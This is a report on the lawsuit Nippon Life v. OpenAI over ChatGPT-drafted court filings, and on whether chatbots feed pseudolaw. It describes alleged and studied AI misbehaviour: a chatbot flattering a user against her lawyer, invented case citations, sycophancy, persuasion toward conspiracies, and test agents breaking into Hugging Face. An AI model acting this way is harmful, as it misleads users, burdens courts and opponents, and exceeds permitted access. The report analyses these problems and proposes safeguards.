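Judges have so far penalized the people who file AI-written documents, not the companies whose chatbots wrote them. In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in a federal court in Chicago over dozens of filings by a woman who had already settled her case. The insurer wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from practicing law in Illinois.

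### A settled claim and about 88 filings

Graciela Dela Torre had disability insurance from Nippon Life through her employer. The insurer began paying her in 2019 for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow, and stopped in 2021 after deciding she was no longer disabled. She hired lawyers, sued, and settled in January 2024, giving up all claims over the policy in return for a payment. The court dismissed her case "with prejudice", which means she could not bring it again.

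A year later, she told her lawyer that the settlement rested on errors and that she wanted to undo it. He disagreed and reminded her that she had signed a release. According to the complaint by Nippon Life (2026), she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly answered that he was and that his reply was meant to manipulate her emotionally. She fired her lawyers and asked the court to reopen the case in a motion that ChatGPT allegedly drafted.

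The motion claimed that her own lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. It cited a federal rule on fraud and misconduct, but that rule covers misconduct by the opposing party. The judge refused to reopen the case in February 2025, writing that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason". She had sued two other companies the day before, and soon added Nippon Life to that lawsuit.

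Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, reports over 60 filings, but the numbers in the complaint add up to about 88 across the two cases. One was a subpoena that gave the insurer five days to produce surveillance records, in a case that had been closed for a year. In another, Dela Torre asked the court to make the insurer's lawyer prove he had been hurt in an accident, although the judge had already given the lawyer extra time. The claimed cost is about $3,400 per filing, which is plausible given that the Oklahoma school district asked for $7,000 over one motion.

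Much of this story is still only one side's account.

| Point | Status |
|---|---|
| Dela Torre settled, and the court later refused to reopen her case | In the court record |
| One filing cites *Carr v. Gateway*, which does not exist at the page given | Anyone can check this |
| ChatGPT told her that her lawyer was gaslighting her | Alleged |
| ChatGPT drafted all the filings | Alleged, partly because they share its tone and its "scales of justice" icons |
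| She could not have filed so much without it | Alleged |
| The filings cost the insurer about $300,000 | Alleged |

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the lawsuit. It argued that ChatGPT is not a person, that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and use a tool to do it, and that it was up to the judge in her cases to decide whether her arguments were appropriate, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. In July it also invoked the litigation privilege, which protects what people say in court papers from later lawsuits, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Law, Privilege Bar Insurer's Pro Se Legal Advice Suit* (2026). If that defense succeeds, the case could end without a decision on whether a chatbot can practice law.

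The case was still pending on October 9, and no reports of a ruling had appeared by early December. A decision to let the case continue would not establish what ChatGPT generated for Dela Torre, because the judge has to assume at this stage that the insurer's factual claims are true.

### Practicing law without a license

Illinois prohibits anyone without a license from practicing law. In 1933, the state's Supreme Court defined the practice of law broadly, to include preparing court papers and giving "all advice to clients". People may represent themselves without a license, but this exemption doesn't cover anyone who helps them. Kalish argues that a friend without a license who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law.

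OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT is not a person does not fully answer the insurer's claim, because the defendant is OpenAI. But the insurer may have chosen the wrong statute by suing under a law from the 1800s aimed at unlicensed individuals. Kalish points out that a 1917 Illinois law, which the insurer did not use, bans corporations from providing legal services and so fits OpenAI much better.

The law's purpose also doesn't match the insurer's loss. In 1841, the Illinois Supreme Court said that the licensing rule protects a litigant from the mistakes of "pretenders". That purpose would fit a claim by Dela Torre that bad advice had cost her money. But the insurer was her opponent, and it would have had to answer 88 hopeless filings even if a licensed lawyer had written them. Its best response is that few lawyers would have filed them, because they could have lost their licenses for it.

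### When information becomes advice

A chatbot can move from general information to personal advice within a single conversation. The warehouse worker might first ask what a discrimination claim has to prove, which a library book could answer. She might then describe her manager and ask whether she has a case, and finally ask the chatbot to draft a complaint. Assessing a client's case and drafting the complaint would count as practicing law under the Illinois definition if a human did them. It is less clear whether someone who types into a chatbot is a client.

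Applying the law to one person's facts is a sensible place to draw the line, because mistakes there do the most damage. After reading a general description of the law, a user still has to decide whether it applies to her, but she may not realize there is a decision to make if the chatbot gives her a finished motion.

But a strict rule against personal advice would also stop a chatbot from asking the worker how her manager treated everyone else and telling her that her claim will probably fail, which is the most useful thing it could do for her. A chatbot limited to general information could explain discrimination law accurately and still leave her as confident in her claim as before.

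### Interfering with a contract

The insurer also accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement. In Illinois, the insurer must prove that the settlement was a valid contract, that OpenAI knew about it and intentionally induced someone to break it without justification, that a breach resulted, and that the insurer suffered damages. The settlement was valid, and the insurer clearly spent money defending it. It is much harder to prove that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intended to induce a breach.

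The insurer argues that OpenAI knew about the settlement because Dela Torre allegedly described it to ChatGPT and because OpenAI monitors conversations. But OpenAI can store or automatically scan a conversation without any employee learning that a particular contract exists or wanting the user to break it. The complaint relies on a 2010 case about software that played the video game *World of Warcraft* for its users. That software had one main use, which the game's owner prohibited, while people use ChatGPT for many purposes, including recipes and homework.

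The insurer has tried to fill this gap with evidence about how AI behaves. According to Kalish, it cites Stanford scholars who found that AI agents show signs the law associates with intent, such as persisting and changing strategy. It also cites OpenAI's description of agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face as "hyperfocused" on their goal. That description is weak evidence about Dela Torre's case, because the agents were trying to beat a cybersecurity test, and she began using ChatGPT for her case more than a year before the break-in.

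Kalish sees a contradiction in OpenAI praising ChatGPT's legal help while calling it a program that predicts words, but both descriptions can be true, just as tax software can prepare a correct return without having any intentions. OpenAI's own intent in designing ChatGPT matters more. The insurer alleges that OpenAI built ChatGPT to keep users engaged, and that this design led it to encourage Dela Torre. The claim would be much stronger if internal documents showed that OpenAI knew the design was leading people into hopeless lawsuits, though it would still be more about careless design than about one contract. The insurer invoked product liability, the law on defective products, in a later brief, but made no such claim in its complaint.

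### Abuse of process

Abuse of process means using a court procedure for a purpose it was not designed for. The person must have an ulterior motive and must do something improper with the procedure. Filing a weak lawsuit is not enough. If Dela Torre's aim was revenge, as the insurer alleges, the subpoena in the closed case and the demand for a lawyer's medical proof are good examples of improper acts.

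To hold OpenAI responsible, the insurer must also show that the company knowingly helped. The decisions the insurer cites for this kind of shared liability come from courts outside Illinois and mostly concern people, such as lawyers, who could understand the lawsuit's purpose. ChatGPT may have processed many angry messages, but people who sue are often angry, and their anger does not show whether the next motion is improper.

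### Does the user's decision break the chain?

OpenAI argues that Dela Torre chose to file, so the insurer should pursue her. Her decision matters, but it would not necessarily protect a human adviser, because a person who talks someone into breaking a contract can be liable even though the other person makes the final choice. Otherwise, the law against inducing a breach would have almost no effect.

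The order of events favors OpenAI on the first motion. Dela Torre told her lawyer that she wanted to reopen the settlement four days before she allegedly showed ChatGPT his reply. The insurer itself also describes her as driven by anger at the company, which makes it harder to blame ChatGPT for her return to court. ChatGPT's contribution is easier to see in the number of filings. A person with painful hands and no legal training would have struggled to write 88 of them without help. A court could reasonably find that ChatGPT made the dispute far more expensive but did not cause it.

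### Company policies and what chatbots do

OpenAI's terms tell users not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice. According to the complaint, OpenAI changed its policies on October 29, 2025, to prohibit people from using ChatGPT to provide tailored legal advice. The insurer cites the change as evidence that OpenAI had tolerated such advice until then.

A rule against legal advice in a chatbot's terms of use may have little effect on its answers, since newer models tend to give more legal advice than older ones. If courts accepted such a rule as a defense, a company could prohibit legal advice in its terms and still provide it. A judge who wanted to change what users receive would have to look at how the model behaves.

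### Bills in New York and Congress

New York lawmakers considered a much broader rule than the one in the *Nippon Life* case. Their original bill, from April 2025, would have barred companies from letting chatbots give "substantive" responses that would count as unlicensed practice if a human gave them, and would have let people sue (Yolin, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, 2026). A New York State Bar Association committee supported the bill in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026), but worried that covering everything from law to interior design could discourage legitimate uses of AI. *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) objected that courts would have to guess where legal information ends and practicing law begins.

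In May 2026, the sponsors narrowed the bill to impersonation. As amended, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would bar a company from knowingly letting its chatbot pose as a lawyer in a way that would be illegal for a human. Telling users they are talking to a machine would be no defense, but a company would not be liable when a user deliberately gets around its safeguards. Only the attorney general could sue, for up to $15,000 a day. The amended bill probably would not cover Dela Torre's case, because nobody alleges that ChatGPT claimed to be a lawyer.

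The bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on June 5, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), and got no further before lawmakers adjourned. NYSAFP (2026), a New York family doctors' association, explained to its members that bills that did not pass both houses in 2026 die and must be reintroduced.

The U.S. Congress' *Curbing Harmful AI Tools By Offering Transparency Act* (2026), or CHATBOT Act, would target chatbots that imply they have a professional license, including by giving "authoritative and conclusive" advice of a kind people expect only from a professional. It would exempt general information and procedural guidance that is not specific to the user. The bill was sent to a committee after its introduction in the House on March 18, 2026, and has shown no sign of progress since.

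A company would break the law only if the output implied a license and also falsely implied that a licensed human had provided or checked it. A company whose chatbot clearly identified itself as AI could apparently let it draft all 88 filings without breaking the law. But any "person injured" by a violation could sue for their losses or up to $5,000 per violation, whichever is greater. That could include an opponent like Nippon Life as well as the user.

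Even a simple warning requirement can be hard to enact. New York's legislature almost unanimously passed a bill that would have made AI companies warn users that answers may be inaccurate, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on November 20, 2026. She objected that the bill also covered artistic content and might violate free-speech protections, according to Campbell (2026), *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*. Requiring the warning only when someone asks for a court document would avoid much of that objection.

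### Who should bear the cost

The best argument for liability is that OpenAI can change ChatGPT for everyone at once, while the insurer cannot and a fine affects only one litigant. Dela Torre described herself as impoverished, so she is unlikely to repay $300,000. If OpenAI had to pay such bills, it would have a reason to find out which features of ChatGPT cause them.

If chatbot makers were liable, a company would pay for the bad lawsuits its chatbot encourages but earn nothing extra from the good ones, so it might stop answering legal questions. Suppose a user pays $240 a year. If one in 10,000 people who ask for legal help causes a $300,000 loss, the expected liability is $30 per person, and the company might keep helping. If the rate is one in 1,000, the liability is $300, which is more than the user pays, and refusing all legal questions becomes cheaper. Free users would probably lose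 access first. Many of them cannot afford a lawyer, and some would turn to a template seller or a business like Clearpoint instead.

Liability for every bad filing would therefore be too broad. A better rule would hold a company liable only when it failed to adopt an affordable safeguard against a problem it knew about. For example, it might be liable if its chatbot kept drafting motions after the user had pasted in an order closing the case. This rule would still give opposing parties some protection without punishing a company for helping a tenant answer an eviction notice.

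### Safeguards short of refusal

The easiest first step would be for a chatbot to look up each cited case in a legal database before showing a draft, and remove any it could not find. This would have caught *Carr v. Gateway*, because the cited page falls within a decision about unpaid overtime. Asking ChatGPT about the case would not have caught it. When the insurer did so, the output included a claim to know the case and a summary of it.

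A chatbot could also state the chance of losing before it drafts anything, though this is harder to do well. Telling everyone the overall loss rate for self-represented plaintiffs would discourage people with good claims. A useful estimate has to depend on the facts of the case, so the chatbot would need to ask for any that are missing. Dela Torre needed to hear that a signed release usually ends a dispute, what kinds of fraud can invalidate a release, and what a failed attempt might cost her.

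Other safeguards could apply during the conversation. When a user asks whether a lawyer is being manipulative, the chatbot could check whether the lawyer is right about the law instead of relying on the user's hurt feelings. When a user pastes in a denied motion, the chatbot could ask what new evidence or legal error would justify another. It could also suggest a legal aid office each time it drafts a document, not only at the start, but these offices turn away too many people for referrals to replace the other safeguards.

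Companies could test this without involving real litigants. They could give a model Dela Torre's release, her lawyer's letter and the dismissal order, ask it for a motion to reopen the case, and record whether it explains the obstacles before drafting. They could then repeat the test with added evidence that the insurer had lied about the settlement. A well-designed chatbot should discourage the motion in the first test and help with it in the second.

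## Whether AI strengthens belief in pseudolaw

Graciela Dela Torre wanted to undo a real settlement under a real court rule. Followers of pseudolaw rely on rules that do not exist and that no court in any country has ever accepted, according to *Pseudolaw and sovereign citizens*, a research paper for the parliament of New South Wales (Hobbs, 2026). A chatbot could talk followers out of their theories or help them argue those theories at greater length. The Australian legal scholar Joe McIntyre fears that AI could "turbocharge" misinformation in the courts (UniSA, 2025).

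### Form over substance

McIntyre compares pseudolaw with chatbots in *Pareidolic Illusions of Meaning* (2025). Both produce text that looks like law, and McIntyre argues that users of both mistake the form for the substance. He gives four reasons why this happens:

1. People see patterns that are not there, as when they see a face in a cloud. Psychologists call this pareidolia. A reader who expects a legal argument may find one in a page of unrelated maxims and statutes.
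2. People treat confidence as a sign of competence. Promoters sound certain, and a chatbot's invented case reads as smoothly as a real one.
3. Both succeed when someone cares mainly about a document's form. A borrower who thinks the right letter cancels a debt will worry about its wording and not ask whether any law gives the letter that effect.
4. Users want the promise to be true. Someone about to lose a house has a strong reason to believe in a free way to keep it.

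The comparison fits fabricated citations well but is weaker for chatbots' other legal work, much of which has real content. Bloomberg Law reported, for example, that Amr Abouelmagd won his Supreme Court order with ChatGPT's help. No pseudolegal theory has achieved anything similar. Because chatbots are sometimes right, misplaced confidence is harder to avoid with a chatbot than with a promoter. A user whose chatbot was right about a filing deadline has a sensible reason to trust its next answer, even though that answer may be wrong.

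Pseudolaw is also less random than the comparison suggests. Hobbs describes it as a separate, internally coherent legal universe. In one Australian case, a litigant argued that every law passed since the country adopted decimal currency was invalid, because the constitution sets the Governor-General's pay in pounds. The conclusion is absurd, but it fits a larger story in which the modern state has abandoned the true law. A chatbot has no such story to promote, so a user will usually have to introduce the theory.

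McIntyre concludes that people can see through these illusions only if they know enough about both law and technology. *Mata v. Avianca* supports this view, since even an experienced lawyer trusted ChatGPT's invented cases. But better knowledge would not stop people who use pseudolaw without believing it. Hobbs describes a New South Wales trial in which a woman apparently used it only to disrupt the trial and try to get the jury discharged.

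### What a template cannot do

Someone who asks a chatbot whether a name in capital letters belongs to a separate person has a good chance of getting an accurate answer, because the chatbot's training text probably includes judgments like *Meads*, the Alberta ruling on pseudolaw. A promoter's template, by contrast, has the same text for every buyer, and the seller has no reason to add that courts reject it.

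Asking a chatbot to explain pseudolegal text could help people like the applicant in *Pivotto*, a 2025 Queensland case that Hobbs describes. She had copied pseudolegal language from a website into a letter to the police and then had to challenge the revocation of her weapons license. She told the tribunal that she thought she was quoting the constitution, and she could not explain what the words meant. The tribunal accepted that she was naive and set aside the revocation. If she had asked a chatbot what the website's text meant, she might never have sent the letter.

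A committed believer in a pseudolegal theory is more likely to ask for a document that applies it than to ask whether it is true. Chatbots sometimes accept false legal premises, and newer ones are more likely to draft documents when asked. A chatbot could therefore reject the strawman theory when asked about it directly and still write a notice based on it.

Language models may also share the first weakness on McIntyre's list. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared humans and models on three tests adapted from classic psychological tests of whether people infer relationships that do not exist. Two involved correlations and one involved conspiracy beliefs. Most of the models showed a stronger illusion than the humans did. On the conspiracy test, the strength of the illusion was related to whether the features active inside a model were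 more about analysis or about the details of the scenario. A user who tells a vivid story of a corrupt bank might therefore get a less critical answer than one who asks for an analysis, though this is speculative because the tests did not involve legal advice.

Researchers could test this directly with few resources. They could take 50 theories that courts have rejected and present each one to a chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a believer's request for a document, and as a request that mentions only the goal, such as keeping a house without paying the mortgage. They could then record how often the chatbot explains that the theory fails and how often it drafts the document anyway. The simulated user should also argue back for several turns, as a believer would.

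### Three hypotheses

AI could amplify pseudolaw, correct it, or recast it as ordinary-looking claims. Consider again the borrower with the homemade $200,000 promissory note.

Suppose a borrower has written to his lender claiming that he paid off his loan by sending a new promissory note. If AI amplifies pseudolaw, a chatbot turns his letters into a 60-page complaint about the note and drafts a new motion each time he loses. If AI corrects pseudolaw, the chatbot explains that a new promise to pay is not payment, and he asks the lender for a payment plan. If AI recasts pseudolaw as a conventional legal argument, the chatbot leaves out the note and drafts a suit claiming that the lender cannot prove it owns the loan. Some borrowers have good claims of that kind, so a judge would have to study the loan documents to find out that this borrower does not.

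Each hypothesis predicts something different in court records.

| Hypothesis | Filings with telltale phrases | Filings that seek the same impossible result | After a judge rejects the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI amplifies pseudolaw | More | More | More motions repeating the theory |
| AI corrects it | Fewer | Fewer | People drop the theory sooner |
| AI recasts it | Fewer | About the same, or more | The same demand under a new legal label |

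Phrases like "accepted for value" would become rarer in filings whether AI corrected pseudolegal beliefs or only recast them in conventional legal language, so a search for those phrases could not distinguish the two. Researchers would also have to look at what people ask for. A borrower who wants a $200,000 debt erased without paying it is making the same demand even if his complaint now cites consumer protection statutes.

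All three effects could occur at once in different people. Hobbs divides users of pseudolaw into four rough types: naive litigants, mercenaries, true believers and gurus. Naive litigants should be the easiest to correct. Mercenaries, who drop an argument once it stops working, have the most to gain from recasting their arguments. True believers would probably ask a chatbot for more pseudolaw.

Gurus could use AI to adapt their scripts to new countries and audiences, but they could also lose customers to chatbots. Hobbs argues that paying even a modest sum helps turn curiosity into commitment. If so, someone who gets a pseudolegal document free from a chatbot may give up pseudolaw more easily than someone who has spent $3,000 on an information package.

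### Rulings that come close

In the article excerpted in *Pseudolaw and GenAI*, McIntyre writes that pseudolaw is "quickly merging" with generative AI. He told his university that litigants increasingly use language models to write their arguments and decide what to say to a judge during a hearing. But the university's announcement does not name a case in which someone used AI to argue pseudolaw.

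Mortgage disputes are a natural place to look, because borrowers have long used pseudolaw to resist foreclosure. In *Hanson v. Nest Home Lending*, two self-represented plaintiffs in Colorado sued mortgage companies over title to a property. In *Order to Show Cause*, magistrate judge Starnella (2025) concluded that the plaintiffs appeared to have used AI for many or all of their filings, based on nonexistent cases, false quotations and misdescribed rulings. One motion ended with a note that it "was not constructed with the assistance of AI", but two of its quotations do not appear in the decisions it cites. After one of the companies pointed out the false citations, the plaintiffs filed a response that contained more.

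The order does not call the plaintiffs' arguments pseudolaw. The plaintiffs argued, for example, that federal banking law did not excuse the companies from state rules on recording property documents. Pseudolaw recast as conventional legal argument might look like this, but so would a sincere lawsuit based on bad research.

Law360's *AI-Fueled Pro Se Suits Pose Rising Risk For Lenders* describes *Harris v. Pinnacle Bank*, a recent federal case in Mississippi. Joseph Briggett of the law firm Baker Donelson says the case illustrates how borrowers use AI to file more sophisticated documents, which can complicate and prolong loan enforcement. Like the debunked arguments in Lee's report on mortgage servicers, his description fits the idea that AI recasts pseudolegal arguments better than the idea that it corrects them, but it would also fit ordinary claims with no pseudolegal origin.

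AI does not always make a filing look ordinary. In a Virginia dispute involving a school board, a defendant named Lucas submitted five filings with 42 fake citations, according to Mealey's *Judge Strikes Pro Se Filings, Says AI-Faked Cites ‘Far Too Common’* (2025). In a passage quoted by Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2025), the judge complained that almost all of her filings contained unconnected sentence fragments. He wrote that readers had to guess what she meant to argue. Perhaps she had rearranged the AI's text or added her own.

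These cases also show how courts establish that someone used AI. The best evidence is an admission. Lucas had previously admitted using AI to write briefs. Some litigants volunteer the information. In August 2025, the chief justice of New South Wales called a self-represented woman "admirably candid" about her use of AI, according to Switzer's *Australians are using AI in their court cases*. In the Colorado case, the main evidence was fabricated citations.

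Writing style is weaker evidence of AI use, because a polished filing may have been prepared with other help. In *Andre v. Warden*, the US District Court for the District of Connecticut noticed that a man's filings were unusually polished and unlike the handwritten ones he had submitted elsewhere. The court suspected that a lawyer had written them and ordered him to say, under penalty of perjury, who had. He answered that a typing service had helped him prepare and format them.

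None of these rulings combines AI drafting with an argument that the judge called pseudolaw, but such filings may not be rare. Hobbs notes that courts record whether someone has a lawyer but generally not whether they argue pseudolaw. Many pseudolaw cases never produce a reported judgment, and the American and British lists of AI fabrications could easily miss a pseudolegal argument that quotes only real sources. One Australian borrower, for instance, cited Magna Carta as a reason not to pay his mortgage.

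Pseudolaw has clearly grown for reasons other than AI. Hobbs lists four: personal hardship, the sense of power it gives people, poor access to ordinary legal help, and promoters' profits. The only Australian study to measure the growth, led by McIntyre in South Australia, found that the pandemic accelerated it and that cases stayed above their earlier level afterward. So a rise since 2022 is not by itself evidence that AI strengthens belief in pseudolaw.

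### Experiments on fringe beliefs

The most encouraging evidence that AI can correct false beliefs comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), an experiment with a now-obsolete model. The 2,190 participants were Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory, and each described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject with it. The conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A person who started at 80 on a 100-point scale would have ended at about 64, less certain but still closer to belief than disbelief.

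The result matters here because followers of pseudolaw also believe in a conspiracy, in which officials hide the true law. It suggests that specific answers can change the minds of people who seem beyond persuasion. But the researchers had instructed the model to argue against the theory.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which researchers told GPT-4o to argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about it. A version without safeguards raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version had similar effects. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies. A corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs.

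Requiring a chatbot to support each legal claim with an accurate source may be a useful safeguard in legal drafting. The chatbot would then have trouble defending the strawman theory, because no court has accepted it. The requirement would be less effective against recast claims, which can rely on real statutes that do not help the borrower.

Chatbots can also strengthen a belief simply by agreeing with it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 language models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic answers about personal conflicts made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet participants rated these answers as better. Many lawsuits start with conflicts like these, and people who are more certain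 they are right have less reason to settle.

### Delusions that develop in conversation

In extreme cases, a chatbot may reinforce delusional beliefs. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) examined users' accounts of harm. One user described a friend who developed delusions after long conversations with ChatGPT. Another asked for advice about firing someone, and ChatGPT portrayed the person as a villain, which the user had not intended. Dela Torre's opponent alleges something similar about her lawyer's letter. These accounts show that users experience the problem, but not how common it is or whether the friend would have become ill anyway.

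*Hallucinating with AI* (2025) argues that a person and a chatbot can develop a delusion jointly, because people use chatbots to help them remember events and form narratives about themselves, and each side builds on what the other has contributed. A self-represented litigant does much the same thing when he keeps describing his grievance to a chatbot and gets back a more organized version each time. If he says that the judge is part of the plot, the chatbot may include that claim in the next version.

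Lawyers who spoke to Futurism suggested that chatbots embolden people with mental health or substance abuse problems to pursue hopeless cases. The lawyers were describing opponents they had not examined, and psychiatrists who studied followers of pseudolaw mostly attributed their beliefs to politics rather than illness. Research on delusions may therefore explain the behavior of a few of the most persistent litigants, but it cannot be assumed to apply to ordinary followers of pseudolaw.

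### Why a litigant differs from a volunteer

In the conspiracy experiments, the researchers decided what the chatbot would argue, whereas a litigant makes that choice himself and usually wants help with his case. If the answer disappoints him, he can rephrase the request, start a new conversation or try another company's model. Even if a chatbot rejected the strawman theory nine times out of ten, a determined user would still get the document he wanted by about the tenth attempt.

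The litigant also has more to lose by changing his mind, which may make a few paragraphs from a chatbot less persuasive. A volunteer who stops believing that the moon landing was fake can carry on as before, but a borrower who stops believing in the homemade note has to accept that he owes $200,000 and may lose his home. He may also lose friends. In the Australian case *Georganas v Georganas*, about 50 supporters in the public gallery stood and applauded as the judicial officer had to leave the courtroom.

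Still, some of the differences make it easier to correct a believer. He can admit doubts to a chatbot without embarrassing himself in front of a judge or his friends. Hobbs warns that ridicule from officials can reinforce the belief that the state is hostile, and recommends empathy instead. A chatbot, unlike a busy judge, can explain patiently and at any hour why a note will not pay a mortgage. But it may not do so for someone who has asked only for a draft.

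The experiments show what chatbots can do when they are set up to correct a belief. To find out what chatbots do in practice, researchers could recruit people who face foreclosure and have already come across pseudolaw. Some would use an ordinary chatbot, and others would use one instructed to check every legal premise before drafting. The researchers could then compare the two groups' filings. They would also have to offer every participant real legal help, because it would be wrong to let someone lose a house for an experiment.

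### What court records can show

Unlike most fringe beliefs, pseudolegal theories can get an official test. A litigant has to put his theory in writing, a judge rules on it, and the docket shows what the litigant does next. In Paul Kimmel's case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, the judge warned him about AI errors on August 29, 2025, and wrote about problems in his filings again on November 19.

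Donald Sauve lost two lawsuits, one handwritten and one drafted with AI, and still planned to file more, TechSpot reported. The two suits come close to a before-and-after comparison. They do not involve pseudolaw, but the same comparison would work for someone who had argued the strawman theory both before and after using AI.

People persisted with pseudolaw before chatbots, so persistence alone is not evidence that AI has strengthened a belief. In a ruling quoted by barnoldlaw (2024), a judge wrote that James Knutson kept using pseudolaw despite failing "on every occasion". Money can also explain persistence. JSS Barristers' *ATB Financial v 1719091 Alberta Ltd* (2025) summarizes a dispute over a debt of about $1.46 million. The court found that one participant, Coe, belonged to a broader enterprise that used pseudolaw to get money and avoid debts. Neither account mentions AI.

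It is just as hard to know why someone stopped using pseudolaw. Hobbs notes that most people use it for a particular problem and lose interest once the problem is over, so a borrower may stop filing because the bank has already sold his house. A switch to ordinary arguments while the case is still open is a better sign of a changed mind, as with the accused bank robber who dropped his pseudolegal defense after reading *Meads*.

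The greatest weakness of court records is that they leave out everyone who decided not to file. Imagine that 1,000 borrowers read about the homemade note online. Before chatbots, 50 would have filed papers based on it, and the rest would have lacked the time or money. Now all 1,000 ask a chatbot, which talks 900 out of the idea and helps the other 100 file. The court would receive twice as many pseudolegal filings, even though the chatbot had corrected 90% of the people who asked.

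A change in the share of self-represented criminal defendants who use pseudolaw would be better evidence about belief in pseudolaw than a change in the number of lawsuits, because defendants do not choose to be in court and easier drafting should have little effect on who gets charged. Researchers could compare that share before and after 2022. A count is feasible, since Netolitzky's *A Legion of Misshapen Cogs* identified 575 reported Canadian decisions that involved pseudolaw in criminal proceedings. Researchers would still have to account for the pandemic, which had raised the use of pseudolaw just before chatbots arrived.

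Judges could also collect evidence about litigants' conversations with chatbots. Starnella ordered the Colorado plaintiffs to explain how they had found their authorities and what they had done to check them. A judge with a pseudolegal filing could ask whether the litigant had consulted a chatbot about the theory and what answer he had received. If the answer included a warning that courts reject the theory, he already held the belief and kept it despite the warning. An answer that the theory was sound would give the court direct evidence that AI had strengthened a belief in pseudolaw.
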